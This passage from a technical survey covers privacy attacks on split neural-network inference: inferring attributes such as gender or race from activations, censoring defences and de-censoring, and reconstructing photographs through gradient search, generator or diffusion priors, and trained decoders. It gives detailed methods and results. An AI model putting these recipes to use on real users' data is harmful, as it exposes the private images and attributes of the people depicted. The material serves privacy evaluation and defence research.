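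Some test designs also make the attack look stronger than it is. Sourget and colleagues avoided one such problem by putting no patient in both the training and the test data. Askari and Golnari classified the average of each patient's outputs, with about three images per patient, so a server that receives a single X-ray might do somewhat worse. A score on the attacker's training data is weak evidence of how well the attack works on new data. In Pu and Takhirov (2024), *Embedding Attacks Project*, a report from TikTok's privacy laboratory, one attack on gender scored 0.827 on its training faces and 0.723 on new ones.

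### Depth and architecture

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so a deeper activation cannot contain more information about an attribute than a shallower one. The deeper activation may still be easier to attack, because it can be smaller or represent the same information more simply. Since the server has the rest of the network, it can run the activation through its own layers and attack whichever output works best, and an evaluator should do the same.

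Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, measured attacks at each possible cut of a network much like Song and Shmatikov's. The attacks became less accurate as the cut moved deeper. Pu and Takhirov draw the same general conclusion, but their results are more mixed. They trained a network to detect whether a mouth is slightly open, then inferred other attributes from the activations of a shallow layer and a deep layer.

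| Attribute | Shallow layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.732 | 0.634 |
| High cheekbones | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Smiling | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Male | 0.723 | 0.729 |

The deep layer lost much of the information about lipstick but no measurable information about gender. Moving the cut deeper may therefore help with one attribute and not another, and the only way to find out which is to test each attribute.

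The evidence on architecture is weaker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, report that transformers leak more than convolutional networks of similar size. Their attack inferred race from gender classifiers with 68.5% accuracy on ResNet-50 and 73.1% on the transformer Swin-T, and with 62.9% on ResNet-101 and 73.7% on Swin-S. However, the gender classifiers were over 99% accurate on their training faces but only about 65% accurate on new ones, while Song and Shmatikov's much smaller network reached 90% on UTKFace. The classifiers had mostly memorised their training data, so they are a poor guide to how much working networks leak. It is also uncertain what the attack predicted, because the 40 standard labels of CelebA, the dataset they used, do not include race. Even if the results are correct, they do not show that attention,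 the mechanism that defines transformers, causes the extra leakage, because the attack was 72.0% accurate on ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows other design choices from transformers.

### Attributes in current vision models

Many newer systems use a large public network, trained on general images, as the client part. Its output has to serve many tasks, so it retains much of the information in the input image. *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on the outputs of CLIP, a public network that matches images with text, identified gender in FairFace photographs with 96.16% accuracy and age group with 60.13%.

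With CLIP, an attacker can infer attributes without labels. CLIP's text encoder converts phrases into vectors that can be compared with image vectors, so the attacker can check whether the victim's vector is closer to "the face of a man" or "the face of a woman". This method identified gender correctly 95.06% of the time but age group only 39.84% of the time, so labels still help with finer distinctions.

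Sensitive attributes can also be inferred from the activations of networks trained without text. Askari and Golnari tested DINOv2, a general-purpose network, on chest X-rays, from which clinicians cannot tell a patient's race. A linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.98 for sex, 0.85 for age group and 0.76 for race. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) compared five brain-scan networks. The success rate for inferring sex, averaged across the two sexes, ranged from 68% to 91% on one dataset and from 69% to 95% on another, depending on the network.

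Identity is harder to extract from these models. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) at Persona, an identity-verification company, tested whether an attacker could tell that two photographs show the same person when neither the person nor the photographs appeared in the attacker's training data. They set the threshold so that about 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers would match by mistake. At that threshold, a linear attack on CLIP matched up to 19.8% of same-person pairs from CelebA. It matched 6.8% with DINOv3 and 5.7% with DINOv2, while the face recogniser ArcFace matched 94.0%.

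George and colleagues describe the general-purpose models as robust. They are more robust than a face recogniser, but the attack on CLIP still did about 2,000 times better than chance, which is 0.01%. Their defence estimates the directions in which people's average outputs differ and removes the strongest 192. On a second face dataset, this reduced the attack's success rate on CLIP from 14.1% to 2.3%. On CelebA, the rate fell only from 19.8% to 13.0%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the protected outputs as near chance.

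These results all concern the network's final output, but they also apply to earlier cuts. An attacker who receives an intermediate activation from a public network can download the remaining layers and compute the final output.

A low score on one kind of leak does not show that a network is safe from another. The brain-scan networks ranked in a different order for sex inference than for linking two scans of the same person. Askari and Golnari found that how clearly a patient's demographics showed in the outputs did not predict how easily an attacker could tell that the patient was in the training data. Features that resist reconstruction can also still be easy to classify. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) trained an extra layer to make CLIP features hard to turn back into images, and image classification accuracy with the protected features stayed within 0.5% of the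 original.

### Censoring chosen attributes

The most direct defence is to train the client part to hide an attribute, which Song and Shmatikov call censoring. In the adversarial version, a third network *D* plays the attacker during training. It tries to predict the sensitive attribute *s* from the activation *z*, while the client and server parts try to predict the task label *y* and make *D* fail:

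min<sub>client, server</sub> max<sub>D</sub> E[*γ* log *p*<sub>D</sub>(*s* | *z*) − log *p*<sub>server</sub>(*y* | *z*)].

Here E is the average over the training data, and *γ* sets the weight of hiding the attribute relative to the task. Training alternates between updating *D* to infer the attribute from the current activations and updating the client part so that its activations hide the attribute from *D*.

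The information-theoretic version has no opponent. It maximises

*I*(*z*; *y*) − *β* *I*(*z*; *x*) − *λ* *I*(*z*; *s*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The activation should be informative about the label, less so about the input *x* as a whole, and least of all about the attribute. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation. The client part adds randomness to the activation, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from the activation together with the true attribute. Since the decoder already has the attribute, the activation does not need to include it.

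Song and Shmatikov tested both on the last hidden layer. They trained a new attack classifier with the same architecture as *D* on the censored activations. Earlier work had tested adversarial censoring with logistic regression, a linear classifier weaker than the opponent used in training, and found much less leakage.

| | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace: task accuracy | 90.38% | 90.15% | 88.15% |
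| UTKFace: attack on race | 62.18% | 53.28% | 53.30% |
| Places365: task accuracy | 91.41% | 90.84% | 89.82% |
| Places365: attack on scene type | 31.03% | 12.56% | 2.29% |
| PIPA: task accuracy | 77.34% | 52.02% | 29.64% |
| PIPA: attack on shared photo | 87.95% | 69.96% | 82.02% |

On UTKFace, adversarial censoring removed a little under half of the attacker's advantage over guessing while barely reducing task performance. On PIPA, both versions of adversarial censoring severely reduced task performance. Stronger censoring did not reliably help, and raising *γ* on UTKFace made race easier to infer, perhaps because the simulated attacker came to dominate the training.

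These tests apply to a network cut at the very end. A phone that runs only the first few layers would need censoring there, where it can reduce accuracy much more. When Song and Shmatikov censored identity in a FaceScrub gender classifier with *γ* = 1, accuracy fell by 45 percentage points if they censored the first convolutional layer and by less than one point if they censored either fully connected layer. With *γ* = 0.5, censoring the first layer reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points, so the loss depends heavily on *γ*.

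Both methods also require the defender to know in advance which attributes to hide and to have training data labelled with them. This is a weakness because a defender cannot learn to hide race from a dataset with only white faces, as in the single-race experiment. Samragh and colleagues trained a smile detector to hide gender and found that makeup and lipstick were still easy to infer. Lipstick is a strong clue to gender in celebrity photographs, so a better attacker might well have recovered some of the gender information.

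### De-censoring

An attack on a censored activation may fail only because the activation now encodes the attribute in a form that is hard for the classifier to learn. Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring method converts the activation to a form that is easier to learn from. The attacker first trains a separate, uncensored network on the auxiliary data to predict the sensitive attribute from photographs, so that its features are well suited to the attribute. The attacker then runs each auxiliary photograph through both networks and trains a converter *T* to turn the censored activation *z* into the matching uncensored features *z*<sub>aux</sub>, by minimising ‖*T*(*z*) − *z*<sub>aux</sub>‖². The attacker trains the attribute classifier on the converter's output, then applies the converter and the classifier in turn to the victim's activation.

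On UTKFace, de-censoring raised the accuracy of the attack on adversarially censored activations from 53.28% to 59.38%, recovering 6.1 of the 8.9 points that censoring had removed. The converter cannot add information about the victim, so the censored activations must already have contained the information it recovered. Information-theoretic censoring was more resistant. Attack accuracy on UTKFace rose only from 53.30% to 54.31%, probably because this method discards information about the whole input and leaves less to convert.

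De-censoring needs nothing beyond what the ordinary attack needs, so there is little reason to leave it out when testing a censored system.

### Removing what the server does not use

Samragh and colleagues proposed a defence that does not require a list of sensitive attributes. The client removes from the activations any information that the server's part of the network does not use for its task.

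The server part's first linear layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, *W*. Suppose the activation has two numbers and the layer computes 3*z*<sub>1</sub> + 4*z*<sub>2</sub>. The activation (2, 1) gives 10, and so does (1.2, 1.6), its component in the direction (3, 4). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), contributes zero, so the client can remove it before sending the activation, along with any sensitive information it contains, without changing the output.

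For a larger layer, a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions *v*<sub>k</sub> and the factor *s*<sub>k</sub> by which *W* amplifies each one. The client writes its activation as a sum of these directions, *z* = Σ *α*<sub>k</sub>*v*<sub>k</sub>. Deleting a direction with *s*<sub>k</sub> = 0 costs nothing. Deleting others changes the layer's output by

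‖*Wz* − *Wz*′‖ = √(Σ<sub>deleted</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub>²*α*<sub>k</sub>²),

so the client starts with the weakest directions and stops when the error reaches a chosen limit. Samragh and colleagues prove that this order is the best one if the numbers in the activation are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Real activations do not, so they add penalties during training to bring the network closer to it. They also train it with some directions missing, so that it tolerates the deletions.

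The attackers in the tests knew the defence and trained on the reduced activations. When the network was split just before the first fully connected layer, the method gave a better trade-off between task accuracy and leakage than adversarial censoring in most comparisons, even though only censoring had labels for the attribute to be hidden.

Deleting the directions that the server's first linear layer doesn't use leaves accuracy unchanged, but it leaks exactly as much as running that layer on the client and sending the result. If the layer turned 16,384 numbers into 128, the client could delete at least 16,256 directions, and the remaining data and the 128 outputs could each be computed from the other. Any further protection comes from deleting directions that the server does use, which loses some accuracy.

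### Is overlearning unavoidable?

Song and Shmatikov suggest that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks, and that there may be no set of features that lets a model determine a face's gender accurately but not its race or identity. Taken literally, this cannot be true of what a client sends, because a client that ran the whole network could send only the predicted gender, which would reveal little about race.

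Their own Places365 result also suggests the opposite. After information-theoretic censoring, the attack on scene type scored 2.29%. An attacker who knew only whether each scene was indoors or outdoors could rule out the categories that didn't fit and double the guessing rate to 2.74%. The activation thus gave the attacker no measurable advantage over knowing the indoor/outdoor label alone, though censoring lowered task performance by 1.6 points. De-censoring raised the attack's score only to 3.10%.

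In one experiment on face images, Samragh and colleagues reduced a smile detector's activation to a single direction, in effect one number. Attacks that inferred gender, makeup and lipstick from the activation became much less accurate.

It seems hard to keep the early layers of an ordinary network from computing features that reveal other attributes. A client can remove these features before sending, but doing so well requires more computation on the device or some loss of accuracy. The claim is therefore most convincing for shallow cuts, which weak devices need.

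### When the attribute correlates with the task

An attacker could still accurately infer two attributes, high cheekbones and an open mouth, from Samragh and colleagues' single number. Both tend to accompany a smile, so detecting smiles partly reveals them. No defence can remove this part of the leak and keep smile detection fully accurate.

An invented example illustrates the limit. A dataset has 500 women, 350 of them smiling, and 500 men, 200 of them smiling. An attacker who sees only the output of a perfect smile detector guesses "woman" for every smile and "man" otherwise. The attacker is right about 350 women and 300 men, or 65% of the people, compared with 50% for guessing at random. An attacker can do at least this well with any activation from which the server can correctly compute whether a person is smiling.

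To hide sex completely, the activations for men and women would have to follow the same distribution, and so would the server's answers. The detector would then have to report smiles equally often for both sexes, although the true rates are 70% and 40%. If it reported 55% for each, it would be wrong about at least 15% of the women and 15% of the men. Any other shared rate between 40% and 70% gives the same minimum of 150 errors in 1,000, and rates outside that range give more. A defender who claims both perfect hiding and more than 85% accuracy on this dataset has made a mistake, most likely by testing with a weak attacker.

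Correlation between the attribute and the task label can also make an undefended system's activations seem to leak more than they do. Pu and Takhirov's attack on smiling was their most successful, but their network had learned to detect open mouths, so much of that score may come from the network's answer alone. Comparing the attack with the baseline attacker, who sees only the final answer, would show how much. The evaluator can also test on a subset in which the attribute and the task label are unrelated. If the task is detecting smiles and the attribute is sex, the subset could contain equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling women and men, so that the network's answer doesn't help the attacker guess sex.

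## Reconstructing an image by searching for a matching input

An attacker who knows the client part's weights can reconstruct an image without any training data. The attacker starts with a blank picture, runs it through the client part, compares the resulting activation with the one the victim sent, and adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference. After a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, the two activations may be almost identical. Whether the picture resembles the victim's photograph depends on how much of the photograph the activation determines and how the attacker fills in the rest.

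### The basic search

Mahendran and Vedaldi used this kind of search to study image classifiers. He and colleagues turned it into an attack on split inference, which they call regularised maximum likelihood estimation. Given an activation *z*, the attacker looks for the image *x* that minimises

‖*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) − *z*‖² + *λ* TV(*x*).

The first term is the squared distance between the two activations. The second is an image prior called total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

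TV(*x*) = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> (|*x*<sub>i+1,j</sub> − *x*<sub>i,j</sub>|² + |*x*<sub>i,j+1</sub> − *x*<sub>i,j</sub>|²)<sup>*β*/2</sup>.

He and colleagues set *β* to 1, which penalizes a sharp edge no more than a gradual change of the same height, so the search can smooth away speckle and still keep outlines. The weight *λ* sets how much smoothness counts relative to a close match. Deeper cuts need a larger *λ* because the activation there determines less of the image. The attacker can choose *λ* in advance by testing values on photographs whose activations they have computed themselves.

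Backpropagation shows which way to change each pixel. The calculation is the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. He and colleagues started from uniform grey and used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel. They took 500 steps for shallow cuts and 5,000 smaller steps for deep cuts.

| Network | Cut after | PSNR | SSIM |
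|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 1st convolutional layer | 39.69 dB | 0.997 |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 2nd convolutional layer | 15.10 dB | 0.600 |
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 objects | 1st convolutional layer | 37.59 dB | 0.996 |
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 objects | 4th convolutional layer | 19.47 dB | 0.694 |
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 objects | 6th convolutional layer | 13.38 dB | 0.163 |

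He et al. treated any reconstruction with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable, so the attack failed only at the deepest cut, the sixth layer. That failure did not show that the information was gone, because a trained decoder reached 15.42 dB there. The images were tiny and the networks small, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Researchers still use the basic search as a test. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), Hoefler, Mueller and Samek ran it on a ResNet-18 for 1,500 to 2,000 steps per image, again with total variation as the prior. Its reconstructions from unsparsified activations reached an SSIM of 0.436.

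### A three-pixel example

Suppose the victim's image has three pixels, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), and the client part is a single layer with two outputs. The layer's weights are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so the first output is the sum of the first and third pixels, and the second is the sum of the second and third. The client sends (0.8, 1.0).

The attacker starts from a grey image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gives the activation (1.0, 1.0). The first output is 0.2 too high and the second is correct. Ignoring the prior for now, the gradient of the squared distance is (0.4, 0, 0.4). Subtracting a tenth of this gradient gives the image (0.46, 0.5, 0.46), and the squared distance falls from 0.04 to 0.016.

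More steps bring the distance to zero, but they lead to the wrong image. Two sums cannot determine three pixels, and every image of the form

(0.2 + *t*, 0.4 + *t*, 0.6 − *t*)

produces exactly (0.8, 1.0). With small steps, gradient descent ends at whichever of these images is closest to its starting point, which from grey is about (0.37, 0.57, 0.43). Starting from black would happen to give the original exactly, but the attacker would have no way of knowing that.

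A prior replaces this accident with a rule. One simple rule is to choose the matching image with the smallest squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The first two pixels always differ by 0.2 and the last two by 0.2 − 2*t*, so the sum is

0.2² + (0.2 − 2*t*)²,

which is smallest at *t* = 0.1. The result is (0.3, 0.5, 0.5). Its activation matches perfectly, yet every pixel is off by 0.1, a PSNR of 20 dB. More computing time would not help, because the distance is already zero.

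The attacker uses the prior only to choose among the images that the activation allows. The prior contains no information about this particular victim, so it helps only if the victim's image is typical in the way the prior assumes. If the attacker knew that brightness in such pictures always rises in equal steps, a prior based on that fact would give *t* = 0 and recover the original. Most later work on this attack therefore tries to replace "neighbouring pixels are similar" with a better description of photographs.

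### Inverting one block at a time, without photographs

In *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), Dong, Yin and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has the weights but no photographs, but they replaced the search for each image with a chain of small inverse networks. The attacker trains one module to turn the first block's output back into its input, then adds a module for the second block, and so on up to the point where the network is split. Once trained, the chain reconstructs an image from a new activation in a single pass.

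Each module has to reduce three errors at once:

- the difference between the block's real input and the module's guess;
- the difference between the original image and the image that comes out of the whole chain;
- the difference between the activations of those two images at every layer of the client part.

The last of these extends the basic search's comparison to all depths. Handling one block at a time makes each problem simpler, and the second error keeps small mistakes from growing as they pass through the chain.

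The modules still need training pictures, which the attacker makes from the network itself. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel over the training data. Dong and colleagues began with random pixels and adjusted them until their channel statistics matched the stored ones. Ten thousand synthetic pictures were enough. The method is "data-free" in that the attacker needs no photographs, but the weights file includes a summary of the training data. Most vision transformers store no such statistics, so an attacker would need another source of pictures for them.

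Dong and colleagues used this method to recover recognisable photographs after 42 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50. On RepVGG-A0, a classifier with 22 convolutional blocks, their reconstructions averaged 18.8 dB, compared with 10.9 dB for the basic search. Reconstructing four images took 0.015 seconds instead of 210, not counting the time needed to make the pictures and train the modules.

Reconstruction quality fell unevenly with depth. Reconstructions from RepVGG-A0 were nearly perfect after the fifth block, even though the network had halved the resolution three times by then. Quality was about the same from the eighth block to the sixteenth, then became much worse over the last two layers. After the final fully connected layer, only the main colour was left.

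### Searching among the faces a generator can draw

If the attacker knows that the victim's pictures are faces, a face generator is a much stronger prior than smoothness. In *GAN You See Me?* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues built an attack called GLASS that uses StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. StyleGAN first converts the list into a style vector, which controls every layer as the generator builds the picture from coarse to fine. GLASS keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for numbers that produce a face whose activation matches the victim's.

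The search has two stages. In the first, the attacker adjusts the random list. A small change to it alters many features of the face at once, which helps the search escape poor solutions. A penalty keeps the list close to the normal distribution used to train StyleGAN, since unusual values produce distorted faces. In the second stage, the attacker gives each layer its own copy of the style vector and adjusts the copies separately to make finer corrections.

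Li and colleagues tested GLASS on a ResNet-18 that classifies 64 × 64 pixel CelebA faces as attractive or not. They trained the generator on CelebA photographs of other people. When they cut the network after its third block, GLASS reached an LPIPS of 0.140 over 40 test faces. The best earlier search, likelihood maximisation (LM), reached 0.298. LM uses no photographs. It generates the image with a small convolutional network and adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels, which favours natural-looking patterns.

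*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* takes the idea further with progressive feature optimisation (PFO). GLASS can produce only what some set of style vectors can describe. PFO also changes the generator's own intermediate outputs, so it can match details that no style vector would produce. It works as follows:

1. Try many random lists, improve them as in GLASS, and convert the best into a style vector.
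2. Adjust the style vector to bring the generated face's activation closer to the victim's.
3. Run the generator's first block, then adjust both its output and the style vector to improve the match further.
4. Pass the result to the next block and repeat until the last block produces the image.

The early blocks control the overall face and the later ones its details, so the reconstruction moves from coarse to fine. In steps 3 and 4, the sum of the absolute changes must stay below a fixed limit for each block. At the middle of three cuts of the ResNet-18, the method reached 27.4 dB with the limit and 24.4 dB without it, and the latter was slightly worse than skipping the block-by-block adjustments. If the changes are too large, the later blocks receive inputs unlike any they were trained on, and the generator no longer works as a prior.

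The paper uses the same classifier as Li and colleagues and compares the attacks by PSNR at increasingly deep cuts. FFHQ is a different collection of face photographs.

| Attack | Generator trained on | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | none | 24.1 dB | 21.3 dB | 14.1 dB |
| LM | none | 28.9 dB | 24.0 dB | 19.1 dB |
| GLASS | CelebA | 29.3 dB | 25.5 dB | 20.3 dB |
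| GLASS | FFHQ | 27.9 dB | 23.4 dB | 17.9 dB |
| PFO | CelebA | 33.1 dB | 27.4 dB | 21.8 dB |
| PFO | FFHQ | 31.9 dB | 24.9 dB | 18.9 dB |

Much of the benefit depended on training the generator on the right faces. With a generator trained on FFHQ, GLASS had a lower PSNR than LM at all three cuts, and PFO had a lower PSNR than LM at the deepest cut. The trade-off between accuracy and realism appeared again, since both methods' reconstructions still looked more like the originals by LPIPS. At the deepest cut, LPIPS was 0.34 for GLASS and 0.32 for PFO, compared with 0.51 for LM.

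The method was less accurate on larger networks and images. With the FFHQ generator, PSNR was 21.6, 19.5 and 16.0 dB at the three cuts of a ResNet-152 that processed faces at 224 × 224 pixels. All the searches in the comparison ran for 20,000 iterations per image, and according to the paper, this amount of computation is the attack's main limitation.

### Guided diffusion

A face generator cannot reconstruct photographs of kitchens or street signs. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a prior that covers almost any subject, the public image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures. It generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually over hundreds of steps. DRAG steers each step so that the emerging picture also produces an activation that matches the victim's.

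The client part is trained on clean pictures and gives unreliable activations for noisy ones. DRAG therefore estimates what the finished picture will look like before it makes the comparison. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the noisy picture at step *t*, *ε*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) is the noise that the model detects in it, and *α*<sub>t</sub> says how much of the picture has emerged so far (0 for pure noise, 1 for a finished picture), the estimate is

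*x̂*<sub>0</sub> = (*x*<sub>t</sub> − √(1 − *α*<sub>t</sub>) *ε*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)) / √*α*<sub>t</sub>.

At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Compute *x̂*<sub>0</sub> and run it through the client part.
2. Measure how far its activation is from the victim's. For transformers, this is the cosine distance between matching tokens, averaged over all tokens.
3. Compute the gradient of this distance, limit its size, and smooth it with Adam, using the gradients from earlier steps.
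4. Remove some noise, using the gradient to steer the random part of the step.
5. Add a little noise back and repeat, 16 times in all, before moving on to the next step.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so the attack decompresses the estimate before running it through the client part. Each image takes 4,000 iterations, with 250 steps each repeated 16 times. If the steering is too weak, the resulting picture doesn't match the activation, and if it is too strong, the picture stops looking real.

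Lei and colleagues attacked two public transformers, CLIP-ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-Base, and one public convolutional network, CLIP-RN50. They used 30 photographs, ten each from FFHQ and the general collections MSCOCO and ImageNet. They repeated the attack on CLIP-ViT-B/16 with a diffusion model trained only on bedroom images. The table gives results for CLIP-ViT-B/16 in multi-scale SSIM, which combines SSIM at several resolutions. Layer 0 is the output before the first transformer block, and layer 12 is the last.

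| Cut after layer | Basic search | LM | GLASS | DRAG | DRAG, bedroom prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.964 | 0.870 | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.974 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| 6 | 0.689 | 0.860 | 0.711 | 0.903 | 0.824 |
| 9 | 0.496 | 0.668 | 0.385 | 0.797 | 0.538 |
| 12 | 0.388 | 0.256 | 0.240 | 0.674 | 0.396 |

At layers 0 and 3, LM did slightly better than DRAG, even though it hadn't learned from any photographs. The activation determines nearly everything about the image at these depths, so a prior helps little. By layer 12, the quality of the reconstruction depends mostly on the prior. DRAG did far better than the other attacks at that layer, but when it used the bedroom model, its score fell almost to that of the basic search. At the last layer, DRAG scored 0.758 on DINOv2-Base and 0.521 on CLIP-RN50.

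Thirty photographs are too few to establish small differences between attacks. Stable Diffusion may also have been trained on some of the test images, since MSCOCO and ImageNet are public. However, Lei and colleagues also reconstructed aerial photographs, which suggests that the attack does not depend on familiar subjects.

DRAG is slow, taking about 33 minutes per image against CLIP-ViT-B/16 on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. The basic search took 7 minutes, LM took 24, and GLASS took between 21 and 97, depending on the generator. DRAG++, a variant that starts from a trained decoder's rough reconstruction, raised the score at layer 12 from 0.674 to 0.726.

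### When the search fails

A poor reconstruction can mean that the activation lacks the information or that the search did not find it. An evaluator can often tell which, because the original photograph has an activation distance of zero unless the client adds randomness. If the search stops at a much larger distance, it missed a better match. If the distance is close to zero and the picture is still wrong, as in the three-pixel example, the activation does not distinguish it from the original, and only a better prior could help.

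A distance close enough to zero to indicate success on one network may not indicate it on another. When Li and colleagues attacked a client part trained with NoPeek, a defence that makes activations less dependent on the input, the final distance was about a hundred times smaller than on the undefended network. The distances between a network's activations for unrelated photographs give a sense of scale.

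A search can also get stuck on an image that any small change to the pixels would make a worse match, even though a very different image would match better. Li and colleagues found that this happened to GLASS at deep cuts, so they trained an encoder to predict a good starting style vector from the activation. An attacker can detect the problem by running the search from several starting points. If the runs end at different distances, some got stuck, and the attacker can keep the result with the smallest distance. If they end at the same small distance but with different faces, the features that vary between the faces are guesses.

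A generator can produce a misleading image of any subject, not only faces. Dong and colleagues give the example of a husky reconstructed as a different breed of dog. To check whether the generator is the limiting factor, an evaluator can search for the input numbers that make it reproduce the original photograph as closely as possible. If even that fails, no activation could lead this generator to the right image. This failure is more likely when the subjects are varied. On CINIC-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, PFO reached an SSIM of only 0.36 at the shallow cut, compared with 0.95 on CelebA faces.

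All these attacks also need a gradient that points towards the victim's image. Without the weights, an attacker can still try random changes and keep those that help, but PFO's PSNR at the shallow cut fell from 33.1 to 19.3 dB when it searched without gradients. Some observations provide no useful gradient even to an attacker who has the weights. When the client sends only the positions of its largest values, small changes to a pixel usually leave those positions unchanged. Hoefler and colleagues found that the search recovered almost nothing in this case, while a trained decoder succeeded.

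The gradient can also point the wrong way if the attacker's model of the client is incomplete. DRAG compares tokens one by one, so a client that shuffles its tokens makes most of the comparisons meaningless. At layer 12, shuffling made the basic search and LM fail completely, and DRAG recovered only some key features. However, tokens keep traces of their original positions. Lei and colleagues trained a small classifier that predicted the exact position of 21% of the tokens, compared with about 0.5% by chance. The attacker can use it to put the tokens roughly back in order. *Position Matters (2026)* instead considers an attacker who trains a decoder on altered tokens like these.

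Lei and colleagues saw the same problem with DISCO, a defence that removes some of the activation's channels before the client sends it. With half the channels removed, DRAG's score at layer 12 was 0.079, because the search was still matching against channels that the client had set to zero. The score rose to 0.456 when the attacker left out the channels with unusually small values.

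## Training a decoder to turn activations into images

A search has to start again for every image, and it needs the client part's weights. An attacker who can only run inputs through the client part can train a decoder instead:

1. Collect auxiliary photographs *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub>.
2. Run each photograph through the client part once and keep the pair (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *z*<sub>i</sub>).
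3. Train the decoder *g* to turn each activation *z*<sub>i</sub> back into its photograph.
4. Apply the decoder to every activation that a victim sends.

The attacker makes all the queries in step 2, so the operator cannot stop the attack by limiting queries afterwards. Step 4 leaves no trace on the victim's device and is fast. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

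### The inverse network

He and colleagues brought this attack to split inference and called the decoder an inverse network. They trained it to minimise the average squared error over the pairs,

(1/*N*) Σ ‖*g*(*z*<sub>i</sub>) − *x*<sub>i</sub>‖².

The decoder does not have to mirror the client part, and theirs had an entirely different architecture. Decoders for convolutional activations usually contain transposed convolutions, which enlarge a grid. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's version, each layer replaces every value with a 2 × 2 block that has the value in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Learned filters then slide over the larger grid and fill the gaps. Two of these layers could turn the smile detector's 16 × 16 × 64 activation into a 64 × 64 × 3 image.

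He et al. tried three sources of query images. The PSNR values below, shown with those of the white-box search for comparison, are for their CIFAR-10 network, which has six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

| Attacker's images | Cut after 1st layer | Cut after 4th layer | Cut after 6th layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own training set | 49.9 dB | 19.8 dB | 15.4 dB |
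| Other images from the same distribution | 49.0 dB | 19.4 dB | 14.0 dB |
| Random noise | 48.6 dB | 12.8 dB | 12.4 dB |
| None (white-box search) | 37.6 dB | 19.5 dB | 13.4 dB |

An attacker who had similar images but not the weights did about as well as the white-box search, or better, at every cut. He and colleagues therefore recommend the decoder even to an attacker who has the weights, as long as the attacker also has suitable images. Random noise was sometimes a good substitute for such images, but only at the first layer. On handwritten digits, a decoder trained on noise reached only 14.8 dB at that layer, compared with 40.7 dB for one trained on other digits.

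### Why squared error produces blur

Many different images can produce the same activation *z*. Let *m* be their average, weighted by how common each image is. If the decoder outputs *g*(*z*), its expected error is

E[‖*x* − *g*(*z*)‖² | *z*] = E[‖*x* − *m*‖² | *z*] + ‖*m* − *g*(*z*)‖².

The cross term disappears because the differences *x* − *m* average to zero. The decoder cannot change the first term on the right, which measures how much the matching images vary. It can only reduce the second term, which is zero when *g*(*z*) = *m*. The best possible decoder under squared error therefore outputs the average of the matching images. More training data or a larger network would only bring a trained decoder closer to that average.

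Suppose an activation shows that a row of four pixels changes from black (0) to white (1), but not where. Three rows are equally likely:

(0, 1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

Their average is (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), a smooth ramp that matches none of them. The same averaging along every uncertain edge in a photograph makes the result look out of focus.

An evaluator can measure how much variation the network ignores by how blurry the reconstructions are, as Dosovitskiy and Brox do. This works only if the decoder has had enough training, because a poor decoder also produces blur.

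### Training without photographs

An attacker may have activations but no suitable photographs for training a decoder. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ginver*, trained a decoder of transposed convolutions for this case. Because they had no original images to compare with the reconstructions, they ran each reconstruction through the client part and compared the resulting activation with the one they had received, as in the basic search, with total variation as the prior. Unlike in a search, they adjusted the decoder's weights, which they could then reuse for every later victim.

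With white-box access, backpropagation supplies the gradient. With black-box access, Yin and colleagues estimated it by adding 50 small random changes to each reconstruction and querying the client part with every altered copy. If *δ*<sub>i</sub> is one change, *σ* its size and *D*<sub>i</sub> the resulting distance between activations, the estimate is

(1/*nσ*) Σ *δ*<sub>i</sub>*D*<sub>i</sub>, with *n* = 50.

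This attack uses queries instead of photographs. The CIFAR-10 decoder trained on about 7,200 activations, and one pass through them took about 360,000 queries. Training takes many passes, so a query limit would be a serious obstacle.

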